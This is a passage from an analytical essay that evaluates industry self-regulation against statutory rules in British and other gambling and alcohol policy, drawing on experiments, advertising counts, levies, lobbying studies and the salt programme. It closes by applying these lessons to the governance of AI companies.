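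The surveys may be a fair guide to how many people remembered the slogan. They are much weaker evidence about behaviour, because they relied on people's own accounts of whether the slogan had helped them. van Schalkwyk and colleagues found that the reports contained little detail about methods and no explanation of what population the samples represented. They concluded that nothing in the reports supported the claims about changed behaviour.

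In 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority, itself a self-regulatory scheme, rejected the group's claim, made in a magazine, that the campaign reduced harm. The group went on claiming success elsewhere. Neil McArthur, then head of the Gambling Commission, said that praise from "the same marketing team that invented it doesn't carry much weight".

### Three experiments with real bets

Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the “when the fun stops, stop” gambling message*, tested the slogan on people in the UK who had gambled before. They gave participants money to bet or keep, and randomly chose who would see the slogan.

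| Task | Participants | Result with the slogan |
|---|---|---|
| Nine 10p bets on a football cup final | 506 | People took 41.3% of the bets, against 37.8% without it; the difference could be chance |
| Online roulette with £3 | 1,500 | People who saw the yellow version bet 3.64% more of their available money; the black-and-white version made no clear difference |
| Football bets with £3 | 1,003 | No clear difference |

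After the first football experiment, industry critics objected that the researchers had left two standard logos off the message, that the bets were too small, and that people were not gambling with their own money. *No credible evidence that UK safer gambling messages reduce gambling* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2020) describes two further experiments that responded to these objections. The researchers used updated messages from the industry's website and raised the sum to £3, which participants had earned in an earlier task and could keep in full if they didn't bet. The researchers had also registered their analysis in advance. The slogan still did not reduce betting.

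The higher betting in the roulette experiment is weak evidence that the slogan does harm. The range of plausible effects, 0.00% to 7.27%, only just excluded zero, and the black-and-white version had no such result. The experiments are much better evidence that the slogan doesn't greatly reduce betting while people are looking at it.

They could not test whether seeing the slogan for years makes people gamble less or prompts a few to seek help. Losing £3 is also very different from losing a month's rent. But the Senet Group told ministers that its slogan was changing the behaviour of millions, and it should have had evidence before making that claim.

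The companies later replaced the slogan with "take time to think". Newall, Hayes and colleagues tested the new slogan in another randomised experiment, reported in *Evaluation of the "take time to think" safer gambling message*, and found no benefit for immediate gambling behaviour either.

### Changing the gambler or changing the machine

More specific messages may work better than slogans. *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure* (McGivern, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people bet less at roulette after a message about their own spending, while a general warning had no clear effect. The experiment had only 45 participants, all casual gamblers using play money, but it suggests that the bookmakers' £250 alert was a better idea than their slogan.

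Jacob, Larkin and Lawrence, in *Safer Gambling Messaging Project evaluation (phase II)*, found that emails and texts from companies including 888 and Betfred generally failed to persuade more customers to use limit-setting tools. A randomised trial by Campbell, Mawby and colleagues (2025), *Testing Safer Gambling Video Advertising*, found that many of the companies' "safer gambling" videos made viewers more inclined to gamble, while a video from the charity GambleAware made them less so. However, GambleAware commissioned the trial, which measured viewers' intentions rather than whether they went on to bet.

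The £2 limit does not depend on whether a player reads a message or wants to stop. Its effect on the most that someone can bet is simple to calculate. With one play every 20 seconds, a player can make 180 bets an hour:

| Game on a betting shop machine | Maximum bet | Shortest time between plays | Most a player can bet in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette before April 2019 | £100 | 20 seconds | £18,000 |
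| Roulette after April 2019 | £2 | 20 seconds | £360 |
| Slots, before and after | £2 | 2.5 seconds | £2,880 |

These are amounts bet, and players lose less than this because they win much of the money back and bet it again. Few people could play this fast for an hour. Still, the limit cut the maximum amount players could bet on roulette by 98%, which no alert or slogan could have done.

A product rule can miss part of the problem. The same machines already offered slots, which play eight times as fast as roulette, so a determined player can still bet £2,880 an hour. Forrest and McHale warned in 2017 that it might be optimistic to change the size of bets without addressing the speed of play and how people pay.

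Unlike a slogan, a limit on everyone stops people from making larger bets even if they can afford and enjoy them. Some shop workers probably also lost their jobs because of the limit. Whether the benefit justified these harms depends on how much less money people lost overall, which the figures on shops and jobs don't measure. Some players may have moved to gambling websites, where there was no legal limit on the size of a bet until later reforms.

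## Advertising limits, research funding and black-market warnings in British gambling reform

The £2 limit on betting machines covered only betting shops, and by 2020 online gambling in Britain was a £5.7 billion industry. That December, the government opened a review of the Gambling Act 2005 to update it for the internet. By then, gambling companies had voluntarily stopped running some television advertisements and had donated to research and treatment, and they were warning that strict rules would drive customers to illegal websites.

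The review led to a white paper in April 2023 and then to several binding rules. Since spring 2025, customers have been able to bet at most £5 on one spin of an online slot machine, or £2 if they are under 25. A compulsory levy has replaced the donations. Since 2026, companies have not been allowed to make customers bet more than ten times the value of a bonus before withdrawing winnings from it. Advertising around sport got no such law. *How did the 'whistle-to-whistle' ban affect gambling advertising on TV?* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2024) points out that the white paper left it to sports bodies and the industry.

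### The ban on television advertisements

In August 2019 gambling companies stopped advertising on British television during live sport, from five minutes before the start until five minutes after the end. This "whistle-to-whistle" ban applied only before 9 p.m. and did not cover horse or dog racing. Lottery and bingo advertisements could continue, as could shirt sponsorship, pitchside boards, and advertising on radio and social media.

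The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, reported that the ban had almost eliminated television gambling advertisements during the restricted minutes and cut them by 78% across live sport broadcasts as a whole. McGrane and colleagues checked this for football by comparing 468 live matches from autumn 2018 with 581 from autumn 2019. They weighted the matches so that both years had a similar mix of channels, days and kick-off times.

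| Part of the broadcast | Advertisements per match in 2018 | Change in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the match | 1.74 | +0.34 |
| Five minutes before kick-off | 0.45 | −0.39 |
| Half-time | 2.43 | −2.18 |
| After the match | 1.21 | −0.01 |
| Whole broadcast | 5.29 | −2.30 |

Advertisements just before kick-off and at half-time fell by almost 90%, so the industry's claim about the restricted minutes is correct. Over the whole broadcast they fell by about 43%, because companies could still advertise before and after the match. The trade body's 78% figure covers all live sport, so it and the 43% figure may both be correct, but a legislator worried about football would have got the wrong impression from the 78% figure.

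Companies moved few of the lost advertisements to the minutes before the match, adding about one there for every eight lost. Torrance, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Whack-a-mole*, see stronger signs of displacement at the 2022 World Cup, when 81% of gambling advertisements came before matches and 16% after them. But if a ban removes half-time advertisements, nearly all the remaining ones have to fall before or after the match, even if companies haven't moved any.

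The 2019 evaluation had no comparison group of broadcasts outside the ban, but it is hard to think of another cause that would have removed gambling advertisements from half-time and left the period after the match unchanged. The evaluation did not measure betting, though there is some reason to think the ban affected it. In *The effect of television advertising on gambling behaviour*, McGrane, Pryce and Field found that men in England bet on football 16% to 24% more often when a match carried television gambling advertisements. Their sample was not representative, and they recommended repeating the study with verified betting records.

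### Shirts, boards and social media

The ban's main weakness was how little it covered. Torrance and colleagues cite research from before 2019 that found 77% of the gambling marketing in sports broadcasts appeared within the coverage of the game itself, where the ban would not apply.

Since 2023, University of Bristol researchers have counted gambling messages on the opening weekend of the Premier League, the top division of English football. The counts cover live matches, Sky Sports News, the radio station TalkSport and social media. The first count found 10,999 messages (University of Bristol, *New evidence exposes huge scale of gambling marketing*), and the second found 29,145 (University of Bristol, *Gambling Marketing and the Premier League*, 2024). Rossi, Moradipour and colleagues describe the third in *Gambling Marketing and the Premier League* (2025), and Gallagher reports the fourth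 in *Premier League shirt ban leaves gambling exposure largely intact* (2026).

| Opening weekend | Messages | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10,999 | First count |
| 2024 | 29,145 | Football adopted a sponsorship code; the researchers slightly revised their counting rules |
| 2025 | 27,440 | Nearly five more hours of match footage |
| 2026 | 15,571 | Clubs removed gambling brands from the front of shirts |

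These totals are rough measures of exposure. The researchers count every logo visible in each camera shot, so a pitchside board that repeats a brand's name ten times adds ten messages. A single match can also greatly affect the total. In 2024, West Ham against Aston Villa had close to 6,500 messages, more than a fifth of the weekend's count.

Rossi and colleagues found 13,262 gambling messages during the restricted minutes in 2025 and concluded that the whistle-to-whistle ban was ineffective. That conclusion is unfair, because the ban never applied to pitchside boards or players' shirts. The messages show how narrow the companies' promise was, but they are not evidence that anyone broke it.

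The same report has better evidence against the 2024 sponsorship code, which football's governing bodies developed with the Betting and Gaming Council. Under the code, clubs should make deals only with gambling companies licensed in Britain. A year later, 13 unlicensed operators accounted for 8.8% of the messages in live matches and on Sky Sports News, although some of their contracts were older than the code. Only 12.1% of messages carried a warning about harm, below the industry's target of 20%. It is harder for companies to explain away missing a target their industry set than to dispute how researchers count logos.

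Premier League clubs promised in 2023 to take gambling brands off the front of their matchday shirts, and did so for the 2026–27 season. Shirt fronts had carried just under 10% of gambling messages in 2025, so the researchers expected little change. They later estimated that removing the shirt-front brands had cut gambling messages during live matches by 10.5%. Meanwhile, gambling messages on sleeves and training kits rose by 362%.

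That increase is good evidence of displacement, but Gallagher's article gives no starting number, so we can't tell from the percentage how much of the lost shirt space companies replaced. They clearly did not replace all of it. Pitchside advertising made up 72% of the messages in live matches, which leaves about 3,100 for sleeves, training kits and everything else combined, while the total for live matches fell by about 10,600 in a year.

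Gallagher compares the 2026 count with those of 2023 and 2024, but not 2025. The total for all media was 43% lower in 2026 than in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a headline calling exposure "largely intact". But much of the decline came from a drop in sponsors' messages leading into and out of programmes, which the shirt ban does not explain. Different fixtures may also have contributed.

*Premier League shirt revenues rise as clubs replace betting money* (Brown, 2026) cites research by the company Ampere Analysis, which found that betting companies had moved to sleeves and training kits but were spending far less overall. Eight clubs replaced gambling deals worth £67 million with others worth £75 million, so keeping their promise cost them little.

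These counts all began four years after the 2019 television ban, so they can't show whether it pushed advertising elsewhere. Rossi and colleagues recorded 34 million views of gambling advertisements on social media in 2025, up from 24 million a year earlier, but companies might have expanded there even without the ban.

Companies can respond to legal limits, as they do to voluntary bans, by shifting to advertising that the rules don't cover. Torrance and colleagues found such shifts under both in a review of 50 publications from 13 jurisdictions. After Italy banned nearly all gambling advertising in 2019, for example, companies promoted lookalike brands such as "LeoVegas.news" in football. Spain did better with a law that stopped companies from using promotions to attract new customers. New accounts and the total amount bet fell permanently, although deposits and the number of active accounts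 did not.

Torrance and colleagues conclude that effective rules need to be both statutory and comprehensive. They have stronger evidence for making rules comprehensive than for making them statutory, but even the evidence for comprehensive rules is mixed. A comparison of 30 European jurisdictions linked more advertising restrictions with less disordered gambling, but did not find that link for outright bans.

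### Who paid for research and treatment

Until 2025, British gambling companies' licences required them to contribute to research, prevention and treatment but let them choose the amount. The government said that some paid as little as £1 a year. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity previously called the Responsible Gambling Trust, which asked companies for 0.1% of their revenue after winnings were paid out. In 2019 the largest companies promised to raise their contributions to 1% by 2023, and donations eventually reached about £50 million a year.

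GambleAware chose which projects to fund, so a bookmaker could not simply order a study through it. But in the charity's early years, gambling executives sat on its board. It also depended on companies that could decide each year how much to give. A charity in that position has a reason to avoid upsetting its donors, even if none of them asks for a favour. The same concern applies to evaluators whom AI companies pay to test their models.

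The University of Bath's *UK gambling industry is using Big Tobacco tactics to downplay harms* (2025) summarises an analysis by van Schalkwyk, Gilmore and others, who called for regulation to limit the industry's influence over research as well as policy.

GambleAware maintained that the industry had no say in its work, and it had called for a compulsory levy. Its record gives this defence some support. As the Responsible Gambling Trust, it published the unfavourable evaluation of the bookmakers' code, and it later commissioned the trial of the companies' "safer gambling" videos, which was equally unfavourable. A GambleAware grant also paid for the 2024 Bristol count, according to the BBC's *29,000 gambling ads in Premier League weekend, says research*, and the researchers called the industry's self-regulation "wholly inadequate" on the basis of that count.

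Donated money did pay for findings that embarrassed the donors, but these studies can't show which questions went unstudied for lack of money. *Regulatory Resistance?* (Wardle, Reith and colleagues, 2021) argues that Britain consistently underfunded gambling research, particularly on the effects of new rules. Even the £2 machine limit, one of the biggest changes in British gambling law for years, was never fully evaluated.

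In April 2025 the government replaced the donations with a levy, which companies must pay to keep their licences. Online companies pay 1.1% of their revenue after paying out winnings, and betting shops and casinos pay 0.5%. Smaller sectors such as bingo halls and society lotteries pay 0.1% or 0.2%. An online company with £100 million left after paying winnings owes £1.1 million.

Half of the levy pays for treatment, led by the National Health Service. 30% goes to prevention and 20% to research through UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency. In its first year the levy raised about £120 million, more than twice what companies had been donating. GambleAware announced in July 2025 that it would close by the end of March 2026.

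These early results are financial, and it is too soon to tell whether fewer people are being harmed. The levy also leaves public bodies in charge of research that may be on the government's own policies. The culture department assessed its own £50 rule for betting machines generously, so independence from companies does not by itself make research impartial.

### The warning about illegal sites

Offering gambling in Britain without a licence from the Gambling Commission is illegal. The "black market" of unlicensed operators ranges from criminal gangs to large companies licensed in other countries. When the government opened its review, the government itself asked whether this market was significant or likely to become so, and the industry was quick to answer.

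Twelve days later, the Betting and Gaming Council issued a press release headed "Black Market Threat", which relied on unpublished work by the accountancy firm PwC. PwC's full report followed in February 2021. Based on an online survey, it put the share of online gamblers who had used an unlicensed operator at 4.5%, up from 2.2% two years earlier. Industry spokespeople said the black market had doubled.

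Wardle and colleagues examined how the press covered the subject from December 2020 to May 2021. Of the 55 articles they found, 40 cited industry-generated evidence and only 15 included any opposing view. The reliance on industry evidence is less surprising given that 33 of the articles came from the gambling trade press. But 13 of the 22 articles in national, regional and political publications also took the industry's side.

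Most readers therefore never learned how weak the claim of doubling was. The Gambling Commission said PwC's figures were "not consistent with the intelligence picture". Howard Reed, writing in the magazine *Left Foot Forward*, suggested that people gambled more online because the pandemic closed betting shops. He also noticed that web-traffic data in the same PwC report showed a sharp fall in visits to unlicensed sites.

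Even if the 4.5% was right, fewer than one person in 200 would have used an unlicensed site, because only about a tenth of the population gambled online. The survey also asked whether people had used such a site, which is weak evidence of how much money they spent there.

There was no credible independent estimate to replace it. Wardle and colleagues could point only to indirect evidence. After Norway removed gambling machines from its market, a researcher found no sign of an illegal market in them. Regular gamblers in Britain did not seem to switch to other products when the pandemic restricted their usual ones. Both cases count against the idea that customers inevitably move elsewhere, but a physical machine is much harder to replace illegally than a website.

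The black-market warning may well be right for some gamblers. Australia banned sign-up offers, yet almost half of the 20 young adults in one study that Torrance and colleagues cite had used them, probably through offshore companies. The study is too small to show how common this is.

A small illegal market could also have a disproportionate effect. Wardle and colleagues mention research by NatCen, the institute that evaluated the bookmakers' code, in which 5% of players generated 70% of online casinos' revenue. Limits on deposits and bets affect these players most. If some of them move to sites with no protections, the limits could reduce harm overall but leave the people at greatest risk worse off.

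That possibility is a reason to enforce the law against illegal sites, but it doesn't justify weaker rules for licensed ones. Governments elsewhere have blocked payments to unlicensed operators and shown warnings to people who visit their websites. In 2019 the industry itself said Britain had been "highly successful" in suppressing the black market, and partly credited the Gambling Commission's enforcement. Only one of the 55 articles suggested giving the commission more resources.

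An industry representative had argued that sponsorship helps customers tell legal gambling companies from illegal ones, but a logo on a football shirt is a poor guide when clubs also take money from unlicensed operators. Brown (2026) reports in *Premier League clubs face sponsorship hit from gambling clampdown* that the number of Premier League clubs with such deals rose from six to ten over the summer of 2026. The government was consulting on a ban.

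*11 of 20 Premier League Clubs Now Carry an Unlicensed Gambling Sponsor* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Entain, a large licensed company, wanted the ban immediately, even if clubs had to order new kit mid-season. Entain would benefit because the ban would remove its rivals' advertising but not its own. The proposal is still sensible, and it follows from licensed companies' earlier warnings about illegal sites.

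### The same arguments in Australia and Finland

The black-market warning predates the British review. *Applying Corporate Political Activity (CPA) analysis to Australian gambling industry submissions* (Hancock, Ralph and Martino, 2018) examines the six submissions that gambling companies and their trade bodies made to a 2013 Australian parliamentary inquiry into gambling advertising in sport. One company, Betfair, had commissioned PwC to study restrictions in Germany. PwC argued that a ban on online gambling would send many customers to unregulated sites.

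All six submissions argued that the industry's own codes were enough and that Australia did not need new advertising restrictions. The reforms that followed banned the promotion of live odds during matches but left other gambling advertisements on air. In 2018 Australia banned those advertisements by law during daytime and early evening sport. The submissions may have helped delay that law, though broadcasters and sports bodies also wanted to keep the advertisements.

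Hancock and colleagues were sometimes too quick to find fault. They say the companies distorted the evidence by stating that most gamblers are recreational and don't have a gambling problem. That statement is probably true, but it doesn't help answer the committee's question about how advertising affects children and vulnerable people.

Finland's government, by contrast, was loosening its rules. From 2027 it will open online casino games and sports betting, until now a state monopoly, to licensed companies. *Corporate Political Strategies and Discursive Frames of the Gambling Industry* (Selin, 2026) analysed 36 statements about the reform that 19 companies and associations made in a 2024 public consultation and 2025 parliamentary hearings.

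The warning about unlicensed gambling appeared again, this time against limits on bonuses, marketing and spending. It made up between 10% and 20% of the arguments in the consultation and more than 30% in the hearings. The share may have risen because companies found that the warning worked well on politicians. But only six of the 19 took part in the hearings, so the increase may reflect who was there. Selin notes that many of those giving the warning were operating in Finland without a licence.

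Finnish companies rarely argued for self-regulation, which had been the main argument in Australia. Selin attributes this to the fact that they stood to gain from the new law. A company that wants a licence has little reason to tell parliament that licensing is unnecessary, and is concerned instead with the licence's terms.

The companies therefore concentrated on details, often arguing in terms of legal rights. The draft law would have refused a licence to anyone who had broken Finnish gambling law in the previous five years. Betsson, an international operator, objected to this as retroactive legislation. In 2023 the police had banned a Betsson subsidiary from illegal gambling advertising, so the group could have been refused a licence. The final law shortened the period to two years and allowed bonuses, which the companies had also wanted. Selin sees the shorter period as a sign of successful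 influence. That is reasonable, but the statements alone can't show why the government changed its mind, and the objection to retroactive legislation may be sound even though Betsson had a great deal to gain from it.

One company, the Finnish operator PAF, asked for stricter rules. It wanted the state to set a single deposit limit across all licensed companies, while others wanted customers to choose their own. PAF already imposed a yearly loss limit on all its customers, so a national limit would have cost it less than it cost its competitors. A national limit would also have stopped gamblers who reached one company's limit from carrying on with another, which no company can prevent by regulating itself.

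## What the alcohol and gambling cases share and how AI differs

In all five cases, companies proposed their own measures while legislators or campaigners wanted stronger ones. For Scotland, where Parliament wrote the rule, the table below lists the alternatives companies proposed.

| Case | Who wrote the companies' measure | What it cost them | Who measured the results | Stronger rule under discussion | What followed |
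|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American alcohol advertising | Trade bodies | The broadcast ban kept distillers off television for 48 years; the later audience limits cost little | Trade bodies counted complaints; academics sampled advertisements | A federal ban on broadcast liquor advertising | Congress passed no law, but the national networks went on refusing liquor commercials |
| England's Responsibility Deal | Companies and the Department of Health | Little, except where brewers weakened their beer | The department, and academics it paid | A minimum unit price | Ministers dropped the minimum price in 2013; the alcohol network closed in 2015 |
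| Scottish minimum pricing | Companies proposed education and self-regulation | Little | Academics compared the proposals with published research; a public agency evaluated the law | The minimum price itself | The law took effect in 2018, and alcohol deaths probably fell |
| Betting machines | Bookmakers | Little, since players could dismiss the alerts | An academic with industry data, then a research institute with a comparison group | A £2 maximum bet | The £2 limit took effect in 2019 |
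| Gambling advertising and research | Gambling companies | Half-time television advertising, and donations of up to about £50 million a year | The trade body and university researchers | Advertising laws and a compulsory levy | A levy in 2025, but no law on advertising around sport |

Companies mostly offered information or limits on where they advertised, and kept control of prices and bet sizes. The main exception was the brewers' weaker beer, which changed the product itself. Among the advertising limits, the distillers' broadcast ban and the gambling companies' half-time ban were the strictest.

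The people who ran a scheme also tended to report better results than outsiders did. Governments did this as well as companies, as when the culture department judged its own £50 rule generously. The gambling industry was right, though, that its advertisements had almost vanished from half-time.

The companies' offers did not reliably prevent legislation. Stronger rules followed for alcohol in Scotland, for betting machines, and for research funding. The offers may have delayed some of these rules, but the cases can't show by how much.

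### When voluntary agreements work

Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues (2013), in *Voluntary agreements between government and business*, reviewed 47 studies of 36 agreements, about half of them on environmental problems such as energy use. They concluded that such agreements can work if governments set them up and monitor them properly. An agreement needs a clear and ambitious target, with a deadline and a baseline for measuring progress. It also needs independent checks, and consequences for companies that refuse to join or fail to comply.

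Companies can claim credit for old progress if measurement begins years before the agreement does. An agreement's coverage also matters. When South African tobacco companies agreed to stop advertising on television, they advertised much more on radio, which reached more people. Local trade associations signed one Italian scheme, but only 22% of their member businesses had heard of it.

Bryden and colleagues observed that some of the most effective agreements "do not appear to be particularly 'voluntary'", because staying out was expensive. Companies that joined some energy schemes, for example, avoided a costly tax. They did not assess the quality of the studies they reviewed, and they could not establish whether agreements work better than laws. The Department of Health sponsored the review to help plan the evaluation of the Responsibility Deal.

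*Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention* (Heenan, Hart and colleagues, 2024) gives a bleaker picture. It collected 111 studies of rules on tobacco, alcohol, food and pollutants in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and recorded whether each study's authors thought the rule had worked.

| Type of rule | Rules evaluated | At least partly effective |
|---|---|---|
| Government regulation | 90 | 58 (64%) |
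| Co-regulation | 4 | 1 |
| Government pressure without a law ("quasi-regulation") | 5 | 0 |
| Self-regulation | 27 | 2 (7%) |

One of the two successes under self-regulation was a code that a public health organisation had written to counter the alcohol industry's own.

This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of laws. Most of the self-regulation concerned marketing, while most of the government rules concerned where and when people could buy or use a product, so the two had different aims. "Effective" often meant only that companies had followed the rule, since just seven evaluations reported health outcomes. None of the studies covered gambling.

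Twelve of the government's rules were wholly or partly voluntary, and half of these worked. About two-thirds of the compulsory ones worked. (The paper gives 87%, but that is inconsistent with its own totals.) Twelve is a small number, but voluntary rules that governments wrote seem to have worked much more often than those that industries wrote.

A scheme can also survive for years without anyone showing that it works. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* compares the Responsibility Deal with All About Health, a Dutch programme of voluntary pledges that also had no penalties. Neither met the conditions Bryden and colleagues had identified, yet the Dutch government extended its programme to 2021, while the British government wound down its own from 2015.

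Dutch organisations, many of them schools, care providers and local charities, wrote their own pledges. Heineken and a sports association, for instance, sent 18-year-olds on mystery visits to check how sports clubs served alcohol. The paper attributes the programme's survival partly to the Dutch tradition of governing by consensus. It did not examine the effects on health, so the extension shows that the programme had support but not that it improved anyone's health.

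### How Britain cut the salt in its food

Britain's salt programme is a well-documented success for a voluntary scheme. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a government regulator, set out to cut average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6. Most of the salt people eat comes from processed food, so the agency concentrated on manufacturers. In 2006 it published voluntary targets for 85 types of food. By 2011 intake had fallen about 15%, to 8.1 grams, according to *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* (Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues, 2026).

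*To Legislate or Not to Legislate?* explains that the agency set each target at a level that some products of the same type had already reached. This made it hard for companies to call the targets impossible. When many large companies reported in 2009 that they had met the 2010 targets early, the agency set harder ones. It also kept a database of the salt in products and collected urine samples from the public. The samples were a good check because they didn't rely on companies' reports or on people remembering what they had eaten.

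British food companies were under pressure to cut salt. *Sodium in Canadian processed foods between 2010 and 2020* describes threats of regulation, praise for companies that made progress and public criticism of those that did not. According to *Multisectoral action to address noncommunicable diseases*, a group of medical experts had been campaigning since 1996, when the government rejected a set of recommendations on salt. The sodium in British sliced bread fell by 20% between 2001 and 2011. Canada also set voluntary targets, but the sodium in its bread rose by 4% between 2010 and 2020.

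The programme could work without people changing their habits. *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* compares food diaries from 2008–09 and 2016–17. Changes to products reduced the sodium in people's food by 12.0 milligrams per 100 grams, while changes in what people chose to eat reduced it by 1.6. Manufacturers removed the salt gradually so that customers wouldn't notice, and they could keep selling as many loaves as before. The closest equivalent in the Responsibility Deal, weaker beer, was also the most promising part of that scheme.

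The 6-gram goal proved too ambitious. Magnusson and Reeve (2015), in *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, note that other countries have used the programme as a model but that it was never on course to reach its goal. Heenan and colleagues therefore count it as a failure, which shows how much their totals depend on how they define success.

A scheme can achieve something without meeting all of these conditions. Magnusson and Reeve report that under a much weaker Australian scheme, the sodium in breakfast cereals fell by 25% in three years. They recommend starting with voluntary targets and adding government control in steps whenever companies fall short.

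Progress in Britain slowed after 2011, when the government moved the programme into the Responsibility Deal and gave companies more say over targets and monitoring. Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019) found in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* that the yearly fall in intake shrank from 0.20 grams to 0.11 for men and from 0.12 grams to 0.07 for women. Bandy and colleagues cite survey data in which average intake rose slightly, to 8.4 grams by 2017–18.

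Laverty and colleagues blame the deal for about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease by 2018, assuming that salt intake would otherwise have kept falling at the old rate. But companies may have made the easiest cuts first, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that many people dislike unsalted food. The timing suggests that weaker oversight contributed, but it is hard to know how much without a comparison country.

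### Snowdon's objection

In *The Corporate Playbook* (2025), Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs argues that research on companies' political tactics doesn't show that harmful industries behave differently from others. He points out that none of the 35 studies Ulucanlar and colleagues reviewed compared these industries with a harmless one. Other researchers have found similar tactics among companies that make medicines and baby formula. Snowdon concludes that any industry would probably act this way under the same pressure.

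Health campaigners use nearly all the same tactics. Snowdon's main example is Action on Smoking and Health, which campaigned for England's 2007 smoking ban. By its own staff's account, it lobbied MPs, commissioned research, built a coalition, tried to split pubs from tobacco companies, and pressured employers with the threat of lawsuits from employees. Snowdon matches these actions to five of the six tactics researchers had listed for the tobacco industry. He acknowledges a few exceptions, such as financial inducements to politicians and corporate social responsibility schemes.

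He also shows that some researchers claim too much. One Australian study examined five alcohol industry submissions to an inquiry but none of the other 87. It still concluded that governments cared more about the industry's financial interests than about protecting unborn children.

Both sides have funders with a stake in the argument. Tobacco companies, including British American Tobacco, have given money to the Institute of Economic Affairs, which has not published a full list of its donors. Ulucanlar and colleagues received some funding from anti-tobacco campaigners. These funding ties are a reason to check both sides' claims carefully, but they don't show which side is right.

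Snowdon is largely right about the tactics. A legislator can learn almost nothing about whether a company's proposal would work from the fact that the company hired lobbyists and commissioned a report. But the best evidence in the five cases comes from the comparison of betting shops with and without the bookmakers' code and from the randomised experiments on the gambling slogan, and it would be just as strong if health charities lobbied exactly as companies do.

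Campaigners also can't make much use of policy substitution, the tactic that matters most here. A bookmaker can offer to restrict its own betting machines if ministers drop a law, but a charity has no similar business to restrict. Snowdon accepts that campaigners use the tactic less often, and his main example of them using it is Action on Smoking and Health pressing for a full smoking ban in place of a partial one.

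If Snowdon is right that any industry under pressure behaves this way, alcohol and gambling become better guides to AI, because their behaviour would come from their political situation, which AI companies increasingly share, rather than from their products.

### Which codes researchers study

The five cases are well documented because people fought over them. Researchers have much less reason to study a code that works and that nobody wants to replace, so failures may be over-represented. Bryden and colleagues raised this possibility, though they thought unusually successful agreements might also attract evaluators. Companies also have reasons to publicise success, which tends to over-represent successes.

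Heenan and colleagues' figures therefore don't mean that the next voluntary code has a 93% chance of failing. Selection matters less when explaining why a particular code failed. The distillers' ban collapsed because their competitors had never joined it, and that would be true even if many other codes had succeeded.

### Where AI differs

Brewers and casinos earn more when people drink and gamble more, and some of their best customers are the people they harm most. AI companies don't profit from a catastrophe, and their own staff could be among the victims. They therefore do better on Ofcom's questions about incentives, at least for the gravest dangers, and their stated concern about these dangers is more believable. The comparison with gambling is closer for companies that earn more when lonely people use their chatbots all day.

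Competition weakens this advantage, as it weakened the distillers' ban. A company that delays a model for more testing bears the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit and its rivals carry on.

The gravest harms also have no record to measure. Researchers could count alcohol deaths in Scotland every month, but nobody can count AI catastrophes that haven't happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year and that a safety measure halves it. The chance of getting through ten years safely would be:

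- without the measure: 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%
- with the measure: 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%

When a harm is rare, ten safe years are likely with or without a measure to prevent it, so they reveal very little about whether the measure worked. This makes proposals much harder to judge, and a company's assurances deserve less trust because experience is unlikely to expose a false one. Critics have the same difficulty showing that a measure is useless. Legislators can ask for evidence on more common harms, such as fraud, because these leave records.

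AI also differs in who has the expertise. University researchers had studied alcohol prices for decades and often knew the evidence better than the companies did, whereas much of the knowledge about the newest AI models is inside the companies that build them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) warns that regulators in complex technical fields struggle to avoid deferring to the firms they oversee, which can happen through ordinary contact, without any corruption. AI companies' proposals are therefore more worth reading than a brewer's, but also harder to check.

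Ball's solution is for governments to authorise competing private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteer. Certified developers would get protection from some lawsuits over how customers misuse their models, which gives them an incentive to join, as Bryden and colleagues recommend. But certifiers might compete for developers' business by being lenient, so Ball includes safeguards against this. He also acknowledges that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes had recruited capable staff, so governments can build some expertise of their own.

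AI also changes much faster than alcoholic drinks do. Scotland took ten years to go from its first consultation to a minimum price for alcohol. Ball notes that many legal definitions of the most advanced AI models soon became outdated because they would have missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training. AI companies therefore have a better case for flexible rules than alcohol companies had.

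That doesn't mean the companies should write the rules. The Food Standards Agency didn't need a new law to revise its salt targets after three years. A company can also weaken its own policy as quickly as it can update it, as the brewers did when they deleted their guideline on showing people drinking.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Alcohol and gambling companies usually play down the harm their products do, but some AI executives have said that AI could wipe out humanity. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that such warnings serve the companies by drawing attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. They also make the companies look like the only people able to control the technology.

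Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing larger models, but none of them paused. That May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction. In September, the president of the European Commission repeated the statement's words and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had adopted. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned this together and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the message worked.

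This account is plausible but incomplete, because people with much less to gain have given the same warning. The statement's signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about the problem of controlling machines more intelligent than people in 1965, before any of these companies existed. The warnings also didn't spare the companies from regulation, since the final AI Act put extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

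Some critics suspect that companies want strict rules to keep out smaller competitors. Ball replies that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades, though he says they have used existing ones to their advantage. Technology companies' past behaviour is only a rough guide to that of AI companies, because few earlier technology companies described their own products as a threat to civilisation.

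An executive who admits that a product is dangerous is more believable on that point than one who denies it, because the admission could bring regulation or frighten customers. The admission is still weaker evidence than it first appears, because AI powerful enough to threaten humanity may also sound like a good investment. It also provides almost no support for the company's preferred remedy. The alcohol companies in Scotland agreed with the government that drinking did harm, then recommended some of the measures least likely to reduce that harm.
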